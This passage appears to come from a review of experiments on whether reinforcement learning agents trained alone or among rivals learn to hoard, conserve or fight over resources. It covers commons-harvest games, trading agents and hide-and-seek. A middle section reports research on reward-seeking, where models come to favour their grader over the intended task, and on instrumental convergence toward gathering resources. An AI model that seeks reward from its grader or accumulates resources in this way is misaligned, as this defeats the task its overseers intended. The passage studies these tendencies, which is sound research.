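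Suppose, with invented figures, that a network estimates the value to a household of holding one, two or three units of savings at 100, 102 and 103.2. After a bad quarter, these estimates fall to 99.5, 101.8 and 103.1. The second unit now adds 2.3 instead of 2.0, and the third adds 1.3 instead of 1.2, so the household has more reason to save. The gap between these gains has widened from 0.8 to 1.0, so the benefit of saving another unit falls faster as savings grow. The household spends less from day to day than before, but it would spend more of a large windfall than it would have before.

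Both effects appeared in Kaplowitz's simulation. To measure the first, Kaplowitz gave each household an unemployment score between 0 and 1 that gave recent quarters more weight but left out the latest two. Among households with the same savings and income, consumption was 0.0378 units lower for each full point on this score. A household that scored 0.2 higher than another would spend about $70 less a quarter. The corresponding estimate for real households is about seven times as large, but it comes from data collected every two years and may not be comparable.

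To measure the second effect, Kaplowitz split the households at median wealth, waited eight quarters, and calculated how much of a $7,200 payment the unemployed ones would spend. The table shows the results for splits made at different times, alongside estimates for real households during the Covid-19 recession.

| When the households were divided | Share spent, less wealthy half | Share spent, wealthier half |
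|---|---|---|
| Real households | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| After 5 quarters | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| After 10 quarters | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| After 15 quarters | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| After 30 quarters | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The match at the start is close, though with so few households the difference is only weakly significant. From 15 quarters on, the two halves are statistically indistinguishable.

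A household that expected more unemployment would behave differently from the agents in the main simulation. Kaplowitz calculated the best policy for a household that overestimates its risk of being out of work by about half. This household consumed less at every level of wealth, as the theory of precautionary saving predicts, but it also spent less of a windfall. The extra saving in the main simulation therefore seems to come from errors in the estimated values, since the agents there hold no explicit beliefs about their chances of losing a job.

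Hardship caused only by bad luck can thus leave a lone agent with a tendency to hold more than an otherwise identical agent would. But Kaplowitz's result compares learners with one another. Compared with the exact solution, the households consumed too much on average over the 50 quarters, so as a group they saved too little. In a separate test with two households, the one that went through four quarters of unemployment consumed less than the exact solution when its savings were low and more when they were high. The one that kept its job consumed more than the exact solution at every level of savings.

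The effect also wears off. Kaplowitz reports one run of 240 quarters, or 60 years, in which the policy drifted away from the exact solution and then came most of the way back. This would be expected of an agent whose adjustments get smaller over time and whose good and bad luck even out. But an agent that stopped learning after a bad stretch could not correct itself, and developers normally stop training before they release an agent.

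### From one task to many

Agents in text adventure games have more options than households that only eat and save, because they can bargain, lie and seize things. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI from 134 of these games, containing more than half a million scenes. A language model labelled the scenes for harm and for economic, physical and social power. An agent trained to collect the games' rewards was less moral and less averse to power than one that chose its actions at random.

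Although only one agent was trained, this was not much of a test of solitude, because human writers had filled the games with competitors, enemies and people to impress. The writers also decided which choices led to success. If taking power did, that may reflect what makes a good story more than what an agent needs in an uncertain world.

More recent work examines how training on many tasks changes an agent's general tendencies, rather than what a single task rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to competing AI systems, to describe changes inside one system as it trains. Actions that become more or less likely take the place of individuals that leave more or fewer copies. The paper's first experiment gives each action a hidden quality, which determines the reward, and a trait that does not affect the reward. The trait became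 more common during training when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. If none of the available actions had the trait, nothing changed.

Selection of this kind doesn't need a population of agents, because making one of a single agent's possible actions more probable makes the others less probable. An agent could learn to gather resources in the same way if the actions that earned reward also happened to gather more, even if gathering itself earned no reward. This is an inference from the experiment, which had no resources in it.

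Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Its example is reward-seeking, in which a model comes to care about whatever produces its reward, such as the program that grades it, instead of the task its designers intended. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

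A rough calculation, not taken from either work, illustrates why training in several environments favors general strategies. Suppose each training episode multiplies the odds of any strategy that succeeds in it by 1.01, and there are 1,000 episodes. In a single environment, a trick that works only there and a strategy that works anywhere both become about 21,000 times as likely relative to strategies that fail, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the episodes are split evenly over ten environments, each local trick succeeds in only 100 episodes and gains a factor of 2.7. The general strategy still gains a factor of 21,000, so it could overtake the local tricks even if it began 7,000 times rarer.

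The calculation assumes that what an agent learns in one environment carries over fully to the next, which may not happen in real training. The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, sided more with their grader than earlier ones. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find it.

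If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, gathering resources is another strategy that could work across environments. An agent trained alone on a wide range of tasks might then become more acquisitive than one trained on a single task, though nobody has shown this. Gathering would have to raise reward in most of the training tasks even after accounting for the time it takes, and many tasks end before a stock could become useful. Varied training could also make an agent less acquisitive. An agent that met storable grain in some environments and rotting grain in others might learn to check whether food keeps instead of always gathering it.

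If the prediction holds for resources, it complicates any comparison with competitive training. Opponents that learn keep changing the problem, so an agent that trains against them faces more varied situations than one that repeats the same solitary task. That variety alone might make the agent more acquisitive, even if the rivalry itself had no effect.

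## The same environment with one learner and with many

The most direct way to find out how rivals change what an agent learns is to train one agent alone and then train several together in the same game. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind came close to doing this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents gather apples from a common stock that regrows.

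### The commons game

The game takes place on a grid. An agent that steps onto an apple earns one point, and the apple disappears. The chance that it grows back in the same place depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples remaining nearby | Chance of regrowing at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

If agents take all the apples in a patch, none grow back until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. Nobody gains or loses points directly from this, but the target can't collect apples while away, and the agent that fired has used time to aim.

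Each agent learns separately by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from the part of the grid the agent can see. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one. Perolat and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, at 0.99.

An agent that earns a flat point per apple has no reason to store apples, but it may have a reason to leave some uneaten. Suppose one apple remains in a patch with room for four more. At each step, the chance that at least one of the four grows back is about 3.9 per cent. An agent that always leaves the last apple and eats each new one can expect about 3.9 points of discounted reward, against 1 point for eating the last apple now. With γ at 0.9, leaving it would be worth only about 0.35 points, so even a lone agent should strip the patch. These figures are calculated from the regrowth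 rule, ignoring walking time, and do not come from the study.

If rivals passing by take the last apple with a fixed chance of about 3 per cent or more at each step, leaving it is worth less than 1 point, even with γ at 0.99.

Perolat and colleagues trained their lone agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The lone agent's reward rose steadily, and it learned a nearly optimal policy that kept the apples growing. So learning to conserve, at least, does not require rivals. The result is weaker evidence about uncertainty, because the agent held back to let the apples multiply, and it would have the same reason to do so if they regrew on a fixed schedule.

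### Twelve learners

The researchers then trained twelve agents together on a larger map. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they came across, which left plenty to regrow. Over roughly the first 900 episodes they learned to head for the densest patches. They also stopped using the beam, which had brought them no benefit.

Every agent had become better at collecting apples, and from about episode 900 they harvested so fast that the apples could not recover. At the worst point, they gathered fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and in a typical episode no apples remained after about 500 steps.

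The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. With apples so scarce, agents learned that removing a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began doing so when apples were more plentiful too. The group ended up gathering slightly more than it had at the start, and the apples lasted the whole episode. Perolat and colleagues attribute this to fewer agents harvesting at any time, because some were always out of the game. The stock could therefore recover even if no agent had learned to leave apples unpicked.

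A run without the beam supports this explanation. The researchers measured how sustainable a harvest was by the average step at which agents collected their apples. This average is about 500 if agents gather evenly over 1,000 steps, and about 100 at most if they eat everything in the first 200. Without the beam, it was considerably lower at the end of training, and the agents often ate all the apples before the episode ended.

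Perolat and colleagues also worked out what each agent stood to gain from fighting by testing different mixes of policies that used the beam and policies that did not. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent did better with the beam however many of the others used it. Yet the twelve agents together would have gathered the most if only five had used it. Each agent therefore had a reason to fight more than was good for the group, as in the "guns versus butter" models. In this environment, though, unlike in those models, some fighting helped everyone because it limited the harvest.

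### Territory and walls

The lone agent had the apples to itself, so the researchers tested whether an agent among rivals would conserve them if it could keep the others away. They gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, and it learned to hold a territory. It moved less than the others and gathered more apples. The apples inside its territory generally kept growing, while the other eleven agents stripped most of the map.

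Ownership seems to have restored conservation, and Perolat and colleagues read the result that way. But they had designed the large map so that one agent acting alone could not eat all the apples. Although a territory is smaller than the whole map, its apples might have lasted with only one agent harvesting them, even if that agent showed no restraint. Moving the agent to the small map, where a careless agent can eat everything, would have helped to show whether the agent was restraining itself.

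In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam. The researchers compared three maps with the same apples in the same places. Walls divided two of the maps into four regions, with one entrance to each region on the first map and three on the second. The third map had no walls. Rewards were most unequal when each region had a single entrance, because an agent could guard it easily. The first agent to learn this took most of the reward for a long time, until the others caught up. On a fourth map, the apples in one region grew closer together and so came back faster, and there the others never caught up. All the agents had the same abilities, so an agent could gain a large and lasting advantage by learning to exclude the others slightly before they learned to do the same.

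These agents learned to harvest faster and to exclude one another when they trained among rivals. Because they earned a point for each apple as soon as they collected it, the experiments cannot show whether they would also have learned to store apples.

### One map with one to seven learners

The lone agent and the group of twelve played on different maps, so the number of learners may not be the only reason they behaved differently. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They used a later version of the game, called Commons Harvest, on a single map with six patches of apples. They trained one agent, then added others one at a time, continuing training after each addition, until there were seven. Each agent had its own network and earned points only for its own apples. The researchers repeated the process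 five times.

A single agent gathered more than any group did in total. Groups of two, three and four still did well in all five repetitions. With five or more agents, the harvest collapsed because they quickly ate everything and nothing could regrow.

Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the same cause as in the fishery model. The agent that eats an apple gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the loss. As an invented example, suppose eating one apple too early leaves the group with 4.5 fewer apples later, and the loss is split equally. In a group of four, the agent loses about 1.1 apples, more than the one it eats, so it should wait. In a group of five it loses only 0.9, so it should eat. A small change in group size can therefore produce a large change in behaviour.

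The agents in larger groups had all practised in smaller ones, which might have affected what they learned. To check, Willis and colleagues took agents that had only ever trained alone and put seven of them straight into the game together. After further training, these agents also failed to settle on a sustainable harvest. In the run that the researchers examined most closely, the agents typically ate the last apple in a patch. This is probably the clearest evidence so far that agents that learn to conserve alone can stop doing so after training among rivals.

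Seven agents that shared their rewards equally still gathered less than one agent did alone, so selfishness does not explain the whole loss. Willis and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating. But they tuned the learning settings on the one-player version, which may have favoured the lone agent.

The results with two to four agents suggest that learning agents in a group can sometimes avoid depleting a common stock without a way to guard against exploiters, such as punishment or reputation. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) states that they cannot, a common summary of this research that seems too strong. Depletion is not inevitable in theory either. In a game-theoretic model from *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026), the stock shrinks as more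 populations draw on it, but under some conditions it never runs out.

The effect of the beam is less certain. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski rebuilt the commons game and trained ten agents with and without the beam. Agents with the beam gathered more apples in total but collected them earlier in the episode, whereas in the original study the beam made the harvest last longer. The researchers also gave agents reputation scores, which fell when an agent fired at others or ate an isolated apple. This slightly reduced beam use and had almost no effect on the harvest. They describe only one trial of each set-up, so the difference from the original could be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to rely heavily on the recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw.

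In larger worlds, agents can respond to rivals by going elsewhere. *Neural MMO* (2019) describes a game in which many agents forage on one map. The researchers trained agents with at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 on the map at once. When they tested the agents together, those from more crowded settings consistently foraged better. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) reports that agents also explored more of the map when there were more of them, and attributes this to competition. Neither comparison includes an agent on its own, and agents that range further for food don't necessarily hold more of it.

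Stronger competition does not always make agents more capable. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents with competitive rewards reached fewer achievements than agents rewarded independently. The researchers changed the reward but not the number of agents, so this result does not contradict the one from *Neural MMO*.

### Scarcity and aggression

In the commons game, the agents create the scarcity they then fight over. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, controlled scarcity directly in a simpler game called Gathering. Two agents collect apples, and each apple returns after a fixed delay, so the agents cannot deplete the stock. Two hits from a beam remove a rival for a set time. The researchers varied the delay and the length of the removal, and counted how often agents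 fired.

Agents became much more aggressive when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed a rival for longer. The presence of a rival therefore led to much fighting only when agents had something to gain by removing it.

In the version of Gathering that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses, apples return after 25 steps and a removed agent is away for 25 steps. If two agents would otherwise split the apples equally, removing one gives the other about half an extra apple for each place where apples grow. A removal of 100 steps would give it two extra apples per place. If apples return faster than one agent can collect them, removing the other agent gains nothing.

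Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher γ were more aggressive, because aiming takes time now and the extra apples come later. When apples were very plentiful, even these patient agents did not learn to fight. The link between γ and aggression complicates the design of experiments on accumulation, because a high γ gives an agent a reason to conserve or save, as the last apple in a patch shows, but also more reason to attack.

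Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and the smaller networks were less able to do it. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive, apparently because the extra practice helped them more with dodging than with aiming. A peaceful result may therefore mean only that the agents had not learned to aim well enough for fighting to be worthwhile.

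### Selling shares beside a competitor

Agents in the apple games hold nothing, but traders with a large block of shares to sell must decide how long to keep them. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly exposes the trader to price swings.

Bao and Liu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis*, gave a mildly risk-averse trader 60 days to sell 500,000 shares. Alone, it sold everything in about 20 days. They then added a competitor with another 500,000 shares, whose best plan on its own was to sell the same number every day. The first trader then sold all its shares within two days, leaving the competitor to bear the fall in price.

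A rival therefore made this agent hold its shares for a much shorter time. Uncertainty also discouraged holding, because the value of the shares themselves was at risk, like that of stored grain that might rot.

Bao and Liu also trained two traders whose rewards depended on which did better. The better one kept its reward, while the other had the winner's reward subtracted from its own. After 1,500 episodes, both were selling well and at similar cost. Within about 500 more, one had learned to outperform the other. By the end of training, one sold everything on the first day, and their combined costs were about twice as high as under independent rewards. When the traders instead shared their rewards equally, costs hardly changed.

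The comparison with a lone trader has weaknesses. Adding the competitor doubled the number of shares for sale, so the trader faced a more crowded market as well as a rival. Even after 10,000 episodes, the best trading costs were about 20 per cent above the theoretical minimum. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2024) also criticises the study's model for not making the lasting fall in price depend properly on the traders' combined sales.

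A small example, not from any of these studies, shows why a rival should make a trader sell sooner. Suppose a trader that is indifferent to risk has 10 shares to sell over two days. Each share that anyone sells on the first day lowers the second day's price by 1. Each share the trader sells also lowers the price it gets that day by 2. The table shows the trader's total loss compared with selling every share at the original price.

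| Situation | Shares the trader sells on the first day | Trader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 5 | 125 |
| Both traders sell evenly | 5 | 150 |
| The rival sells evenly and the trader responds | 5.83 | 147.9 |
| Each trader responds as well as it can to the other | 6 | 152 |

With a rival, the trader gains by selling early, before the rival's sales reduce the price. But when both sell early, both lose more than if they had sold evenly. The last row is the Nash equilibrium, where neither trader can gain by changing its plan alone.

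Training with a rival does not always change how long agents hold a resource by much. Lillo and Macrì trained two risk-neutral traders against each other, each with 100 shares to sell in ten steps. Both learned to sell close to evenly across the steps, which is also what a lone trader of this kind should do.

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, found that traders without memory, which saw only the current price, the time and their own remaining shares, stayed close to the equilibrium. When traders could also use recent prices and their own past trades, they did better than the equilibrium much more often, and for longer.

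In a later study, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) examined how traders with memory keep their costs below the equilibrium level. In all ten pairs they trained, both traders had lower costs than at the equilibrium, and on average the traders sold less at the start and held more shares for most of the episode. The researchers then replaced one trader with a script that repeated the average schedule and trained a new agent against it. In all ten runs, the new agent learned to lower its costs by departing from that schedule.

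Unlike the script, the original traders could react. Koulouris and Campajola returned to the original pairs, stopped all learning, and made one trader begin with the new agent's first trade. The other trader responded to the price change by selling more over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the first trader still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the first trader lost more from this response than it had gained by departing from its usual plan.

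The partner had stopped learning by then, so a fixed policy that reacted to price changes was enough to deter early selling. In principle, an experimenter could write such a policy by hand and train a single agent against it, and that agent might learn to hold its shares longer. In these experiments, though, the policy came from training two learners together. The researchers also kept random price movements close to zero, so a trader could easily tell from the price that its partner had changed its plan. In a noisier market, it might mistake an ordinary fall in price for early selling, or fail to notice early selling.

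## Self-play and population-based training

Each of the paired traders learned beside a separate agent that was also learning, whereas in self-play an agent's opponents are copies of itself. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random, and every player uses a copy of it. After many games, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The improved policy then replaces the old copies, though a few earlier versions sometimes stay as opponents, and the cycle repeats.

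In self-play, the opponents improve as fast as the agent does, so the game never becomes easy. When the agent finds a trick that works, it soon faces opponents that can use the same trick or have learned to stop it. An agent training alone has little left to learn once it has solved its task.

Experimenters mostly use self-play in zero-sum games, where a rival's loss is worth as much to an agent as an equal gain of its own. In a hypothetical example, an agent and its rival each hold 10 units, and the agent can produce 3 more, destroy 4 of the rival's units, or seize 2 of the rival's units.

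| Action | Agent then holds | Rival then holds | Agent's lead | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce 3 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Destroy 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Seize 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

An agent scored on its own stock or on the combined total should produce resources. An agent scored on its lead over a rival should destroy or seize the rival's resources. Seizing a unit adds two to the lead, one from the agent's gain and one from the rival's loss, while producing a unit adds only one.

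The bias weakens as the number of rivals grows. If the score is the agent's stock minus the average stock of two rivals, destroying 4 of one rival's units raises the score by only 2, so producing 3 units is better.

Many games reward only winning, so the size of the lead doesn't matter. An agent that is 3.5 units behind near the end can win by destroying 4 of its rival's units but not by producing 3 of its own. Once an agent is too far ahead for its rival to catch up, another unit is worth nothing, so it has a reason to accumulate until its lead is safe and then stop.

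This bias comes from the scoring, not from the use of copies. An agent that plays against copies of itself but is scored on its own stock should still produce. Bao and Liu's two traders were not copies of each other, yet their combined costs doubled when their rewards depended on which did better.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used self-play to train agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

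A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. After that, the hiders earn 1 point per step if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other change to the score is a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so neither team earns points for touching objects.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Games played by then (approximate) |
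|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the forts | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every spare box before building | Later still |

In the fifth phase, seekers exploit a quirk in the simulated physics. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp and uses the ramp to climb onto the box. If the seeker then grips the box and moves, the box moves too.

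The hiders removed ramps, which they did not use for building, and by the sixth phase they were also locking boxes that they did not need for the fort. They were keeping these objects from the seekers rather than saving them, since nothing carries over to the next game and a locked box earns the hiders nothing by itself. The timing also suggests this, because hiders that valued the objects for themselves would have had no reason to wait until the seekers could use them. The hiders learned to remove ramps after the seekers had learned to climb them, and to lock spare boxes after the seekers had learned to ride them.

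The hiders' task was to stay out of sight, and any ramp or box that a seeker could use threatened that. A researcher who only counted locked objects might wrongly conclude that the hiders were highly acquisitive.

Opponents that learn can find uses for objects that the designers missed, which gives an agent more reasons to keep those objects from them. Scripted seekers that climbed ramps and rode boxes would have given hiders the same reason to lock the ramps and boxes, but a programmer would have had to think of riding boxes first. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last, and box riding came after it.

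Baker and colleagues also tried versions of the game with food. In one, hiders could eat from five pellets in the middle of the area, but only while every hider was hidden. They learned to build their forts around the food. In another, a single pellet disappeared when a hider ate it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square was a fifth or a sixth as wide as the whole area, the hiders learned to enclose the entire square. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

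These agents came closest to providing for the future when they enclosed the square, which secured food that had not yet appeared. But they could not store food, and they needed the walls only because of the seekers.

In a third version, seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected and the hiders lost the same amount. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were unable to move, and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to wall in as much of the food as they could. Trapping the seekers protected all the food without the hiders holding any of it. Confining a rival can be easier than guarding resources when an agent's reward depends only on what the rival fails to get.

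### Comparison with curious agents

A lone agent cannot play hide-and-seek, so Baker and colleagues compared the players with agents rewarded for curiosity. The main method gave an agent a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a state it had visited N times, so the first visit earned 0.1 and the hundredth earned 0.01.

A single curious agent moved boxes a lot when the researchers defined a state by box positions alone. It moved them much less when the definition also included the boxes' rotation and speed, presumably because it could then find new states without moving boxes far. Agents also moved boxes little in two other versions, which used one to three agents and a full description of the scene.

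This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rivals because the reward changed along with the number of agents, and two of the four curiosity versions could include more than one agent. Curiosity also gives an agent no reason to store a box or keep it from other agents.

The researchers then retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five single-agent tasks and compared them with agents first trained with a curiosity reward and agents that started from scratch.

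| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

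The results are averages over three training runs, or six for the marked sites. On the first task, agents from the sixth phase of hide-and-seek did 20 per cent better than those from the first phase. On the two building tasks, agents from the first phase, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as agents from later phases.

These tests measured skill, so they do not show whether the agents kept a habit of locking things away. The marked-sites task could have shown this. It had eight boxes and at most four sites, so at least four boxes were spare, and there was no seeker to keep them from. But Baker and colleagues reported only how well the agents did the task.

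### Survival games with something to store

Agents in *Neural MMO*, the foraging game in which agents trained on crowded maps did better, carry reserves of food and water. Each starts with 32 units of both and uses one of each per step. Entering a forest tile adds 5 units of food, after which the tile has a 2.5 per cent chance of regrowing at each step. The agent earns 1 point for every step it survives, so a reserve helps whenever it might not find food in time.

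Rivals can take that reserve by attacking. Each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. The strongest attack does 10 points of damage, which kills a healthy agent and yields as much food as two forest tiles. By contrast, the researchers call survival "trivial with a single agent".

Larger groups clearly explored more on a fixed map, but the effect was much less clear when the maps varied, because even small groups then explored well. Varied surroundings may therefore produce some of the exploration that the researchers attribute to rivals.

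The comparison between crowded and less crowded training also does not separate the number of rivals from their variety. The groups of up to 16 agents all shared one policy, while the groups of up to 128 had eight separately trained policies. The researchers measured survival and movement but not how much food and water agents carried, so the results do not show whether crowding led to larger reserves. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a later version of the environment with gold, equipment and trade, which would make wealth easier to measure.

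In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) gave agents an inventory for carrying healing items and boxes. The agents had to stay inside a safe zone that gradually shrank to nothing. Fanti hoped that competition would produce complex behaviour, as in hide-and-seek, but agents playing one-on-one placed almost no boxes. Teams of two placed slightly more than one box per game at their peak in two versions, and fewer in the other version with boxes.

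This is weak evidence that competition does not lead to building, because Fanti trained each version for only 10 million steps. The hiders started building forts after about 6 billion steps (25 million games of 240 steps), 600 times as long.

The healing items are more informative. Agents used each one as soon as they picked it up, even though they might be hurt later. Fanti explains that health had no upper limit, so an item added just as much to a healthy agent as to a wounded one. In effect, the agents stored the items as extra health. If we counted only the items in their inventories, they would seem to have saved nothing.

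A more competitive reward did not always make Fanti's agents more aggressive. In two versions, an agent earned 1 point for each step it was alive, and the game ended when only one agent was left. The agents learned not to attack each other. Killing the rival would have ended the game and stopped the survivor from earning more points.

### Selecting agents by their results

Self-play improves a policy by learning, while population-based training also selects among policies by copying better ones over worse ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as a way to adjust a network's settings, such as the learning rate, during training.

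The networks in the population don't have to interact. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues applied the method to machine translation, and Li, Dalibard and colleagues used it for speech synthesis in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019). In the grain example, the equivalent would be to put thirty agents on thirty separate islands and replace the worst with copies of the best. No agent could harm another to improve its own chances of being copied, as it could if all thirty shared one island.

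Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents that played capture the flag in shared games. Each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it back to its own base. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and are sent back to their base.

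Agents that earned a reward only for winning learned nothing, because it was too hard to tell from a single result after five minutes of play which actions had helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. The sizes of these rewards started out random.

Agents of similar skill then played in teams of two, and each learned by reinforcement learning to collect more of its own internal rewards. The program periodically compared two agents from the population by estimating how often a team made up of the first would beat a team made up of the second. If the stronger agent's estimated chance of winning met the paper's threshold of 70 per cent, the weaker agent copied its policy, internal rewards and settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5 per cent chance of changing,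 usually by 20 per cent up or down, and the agent had to play at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

Selection therefore shaped the agents' rewards as well as their play. The internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training but later shrank. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled.

This probably comes as close as any of these experiments to the hardwired drives LeCun described. The designers chose which events could carry a reward, but selection for winning determined the size of each reward. If the game had included a resource that agents could store, and agents with a reward for holding it had won more often, the same process could have strengthened that reward. This is only an inference, because capture the flag has no such resource. The internal rewards act only during training, so an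 agent keeps whatever policy it has when training stops.

The researchers also tested pairs of agents in "fetch", a version of the game without opponents. Agents trained in the full game captured an average of 37 flags per match, while agents of the same design trained only on fetch captured 44. For a simpler design, the averages were 23 and 30. The agents trained with opponents may have gathered less because they had less practice at fetch, and neither group could store anything. Even so, the result counts against the idea that competitive training makes agents gather more in every setting.

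Competition between teams can also teach teammates to cooperate. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues used population-based training on simulated soccer players. The players moved at random at first, then chased the ball, and eventually showed signs of teamwork. The method adjusted a few simple internal rewards, none of which favoured cooperation by itself.

### Individual and group results

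Population-based training can select for selfishness or restraint, depending on whose results determine selection. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) compares several training arrangements in two games, each with five players drawn from a population of 50. In Harvest, as in the commons game, apples regrow only near other apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing. In both games, players can give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

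Each player's reward was its own points plus an internal reward, which a very small neural network calculated from how well all five players had been doing recently. The network could, for example, reward a player for others' success or penalise it for getting ahead. Evolution set the network's weights, whereas in earlier work some of the same researchers had built a concern for fairness into the reward by hand.

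| Arrangement | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No internal reward | About 0 points in total | About 400 points in total |
| A separate reward network for each player, selected on that player's points | No better | Moderately better |
| The same, but cooperative players meet other cooperative players | Very high | Very high |
| One reward network for all five players, selected on the group's points | Also very high | Also very high |

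A group in Harvest collects 400 points if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Matching cooperative players with one another did not help if the players had no internal rewards.

An example shows why separate networks tend to evolve selfishly. Suppose that five players would each get 10 apples if none of them held back. Each player that holds back gives up 2 apples, but lets enough regrow for all five, including itself, to get 1 more. If four players hold back and one does not, the four get 12 apples each and the greedy one gets 14. Selection on individual results therefore copies the greedy player, even though each player would get 13 apples if all five held back and only 10 if none did.

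When all five players use the same reward network, a selfish network cannot gain at the expense of a generous one in the same game. The choice is then between groups where everyone gets 13 and groups where everyone gets 10. Matching players by how cooperative they are has a similar effect. In this simple case, the effect comes from putting similar networks in the same game. Adding up the group's points would make no difference, because everyone in the group gets the same amount.

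Wang and colleagues chose which policies to copy by their individual points, even when all five players shared a reward network. Competition between individuals therefore did not prevent restraint, as long as selection on the internal rewards favoured the group. This also limits how far we can generalise from the claim that markets select selfish AI, because the outcome depends on whether selfish agents can profit from more generous ones.

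The shared network succeeded partly because the design gave every player perfect information about the others' rewards, which real agents would rarely have. As in the commons game, players had no reason to store apples, so the experiment covers only conserving and contributing to a common good.

### Foragers evolved in a crowd

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, by Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, reports one of the few experiments that train agents among rivals and then observe how they treat resources when alone. Up to 1,000 agents foraged in a world that ran for a million steps without a reset. New food grew near remaining food and occasionally appeared elsewhere.

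The agents received no rewards, and their networks' weights did not change during their lives. Each agent could hold up to 3 units of energy and used 0.025 per step. Each item of food added 1 unit, enough for 40 steps. An agent that kept its energy high enough for 140 steps produced an offspring with slightly altered weights, and one that ran out of energy for 200 steps died. An agent could therefore reproduce without gathering more food than its neighbours, whereas some training methods copy only the best performers.

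Two kinds of forager evolved. One travelled in nearly straight lines and ate whatever it came across. The other stayed near a patch of food and left some uneaten, which allowed the food to spread.

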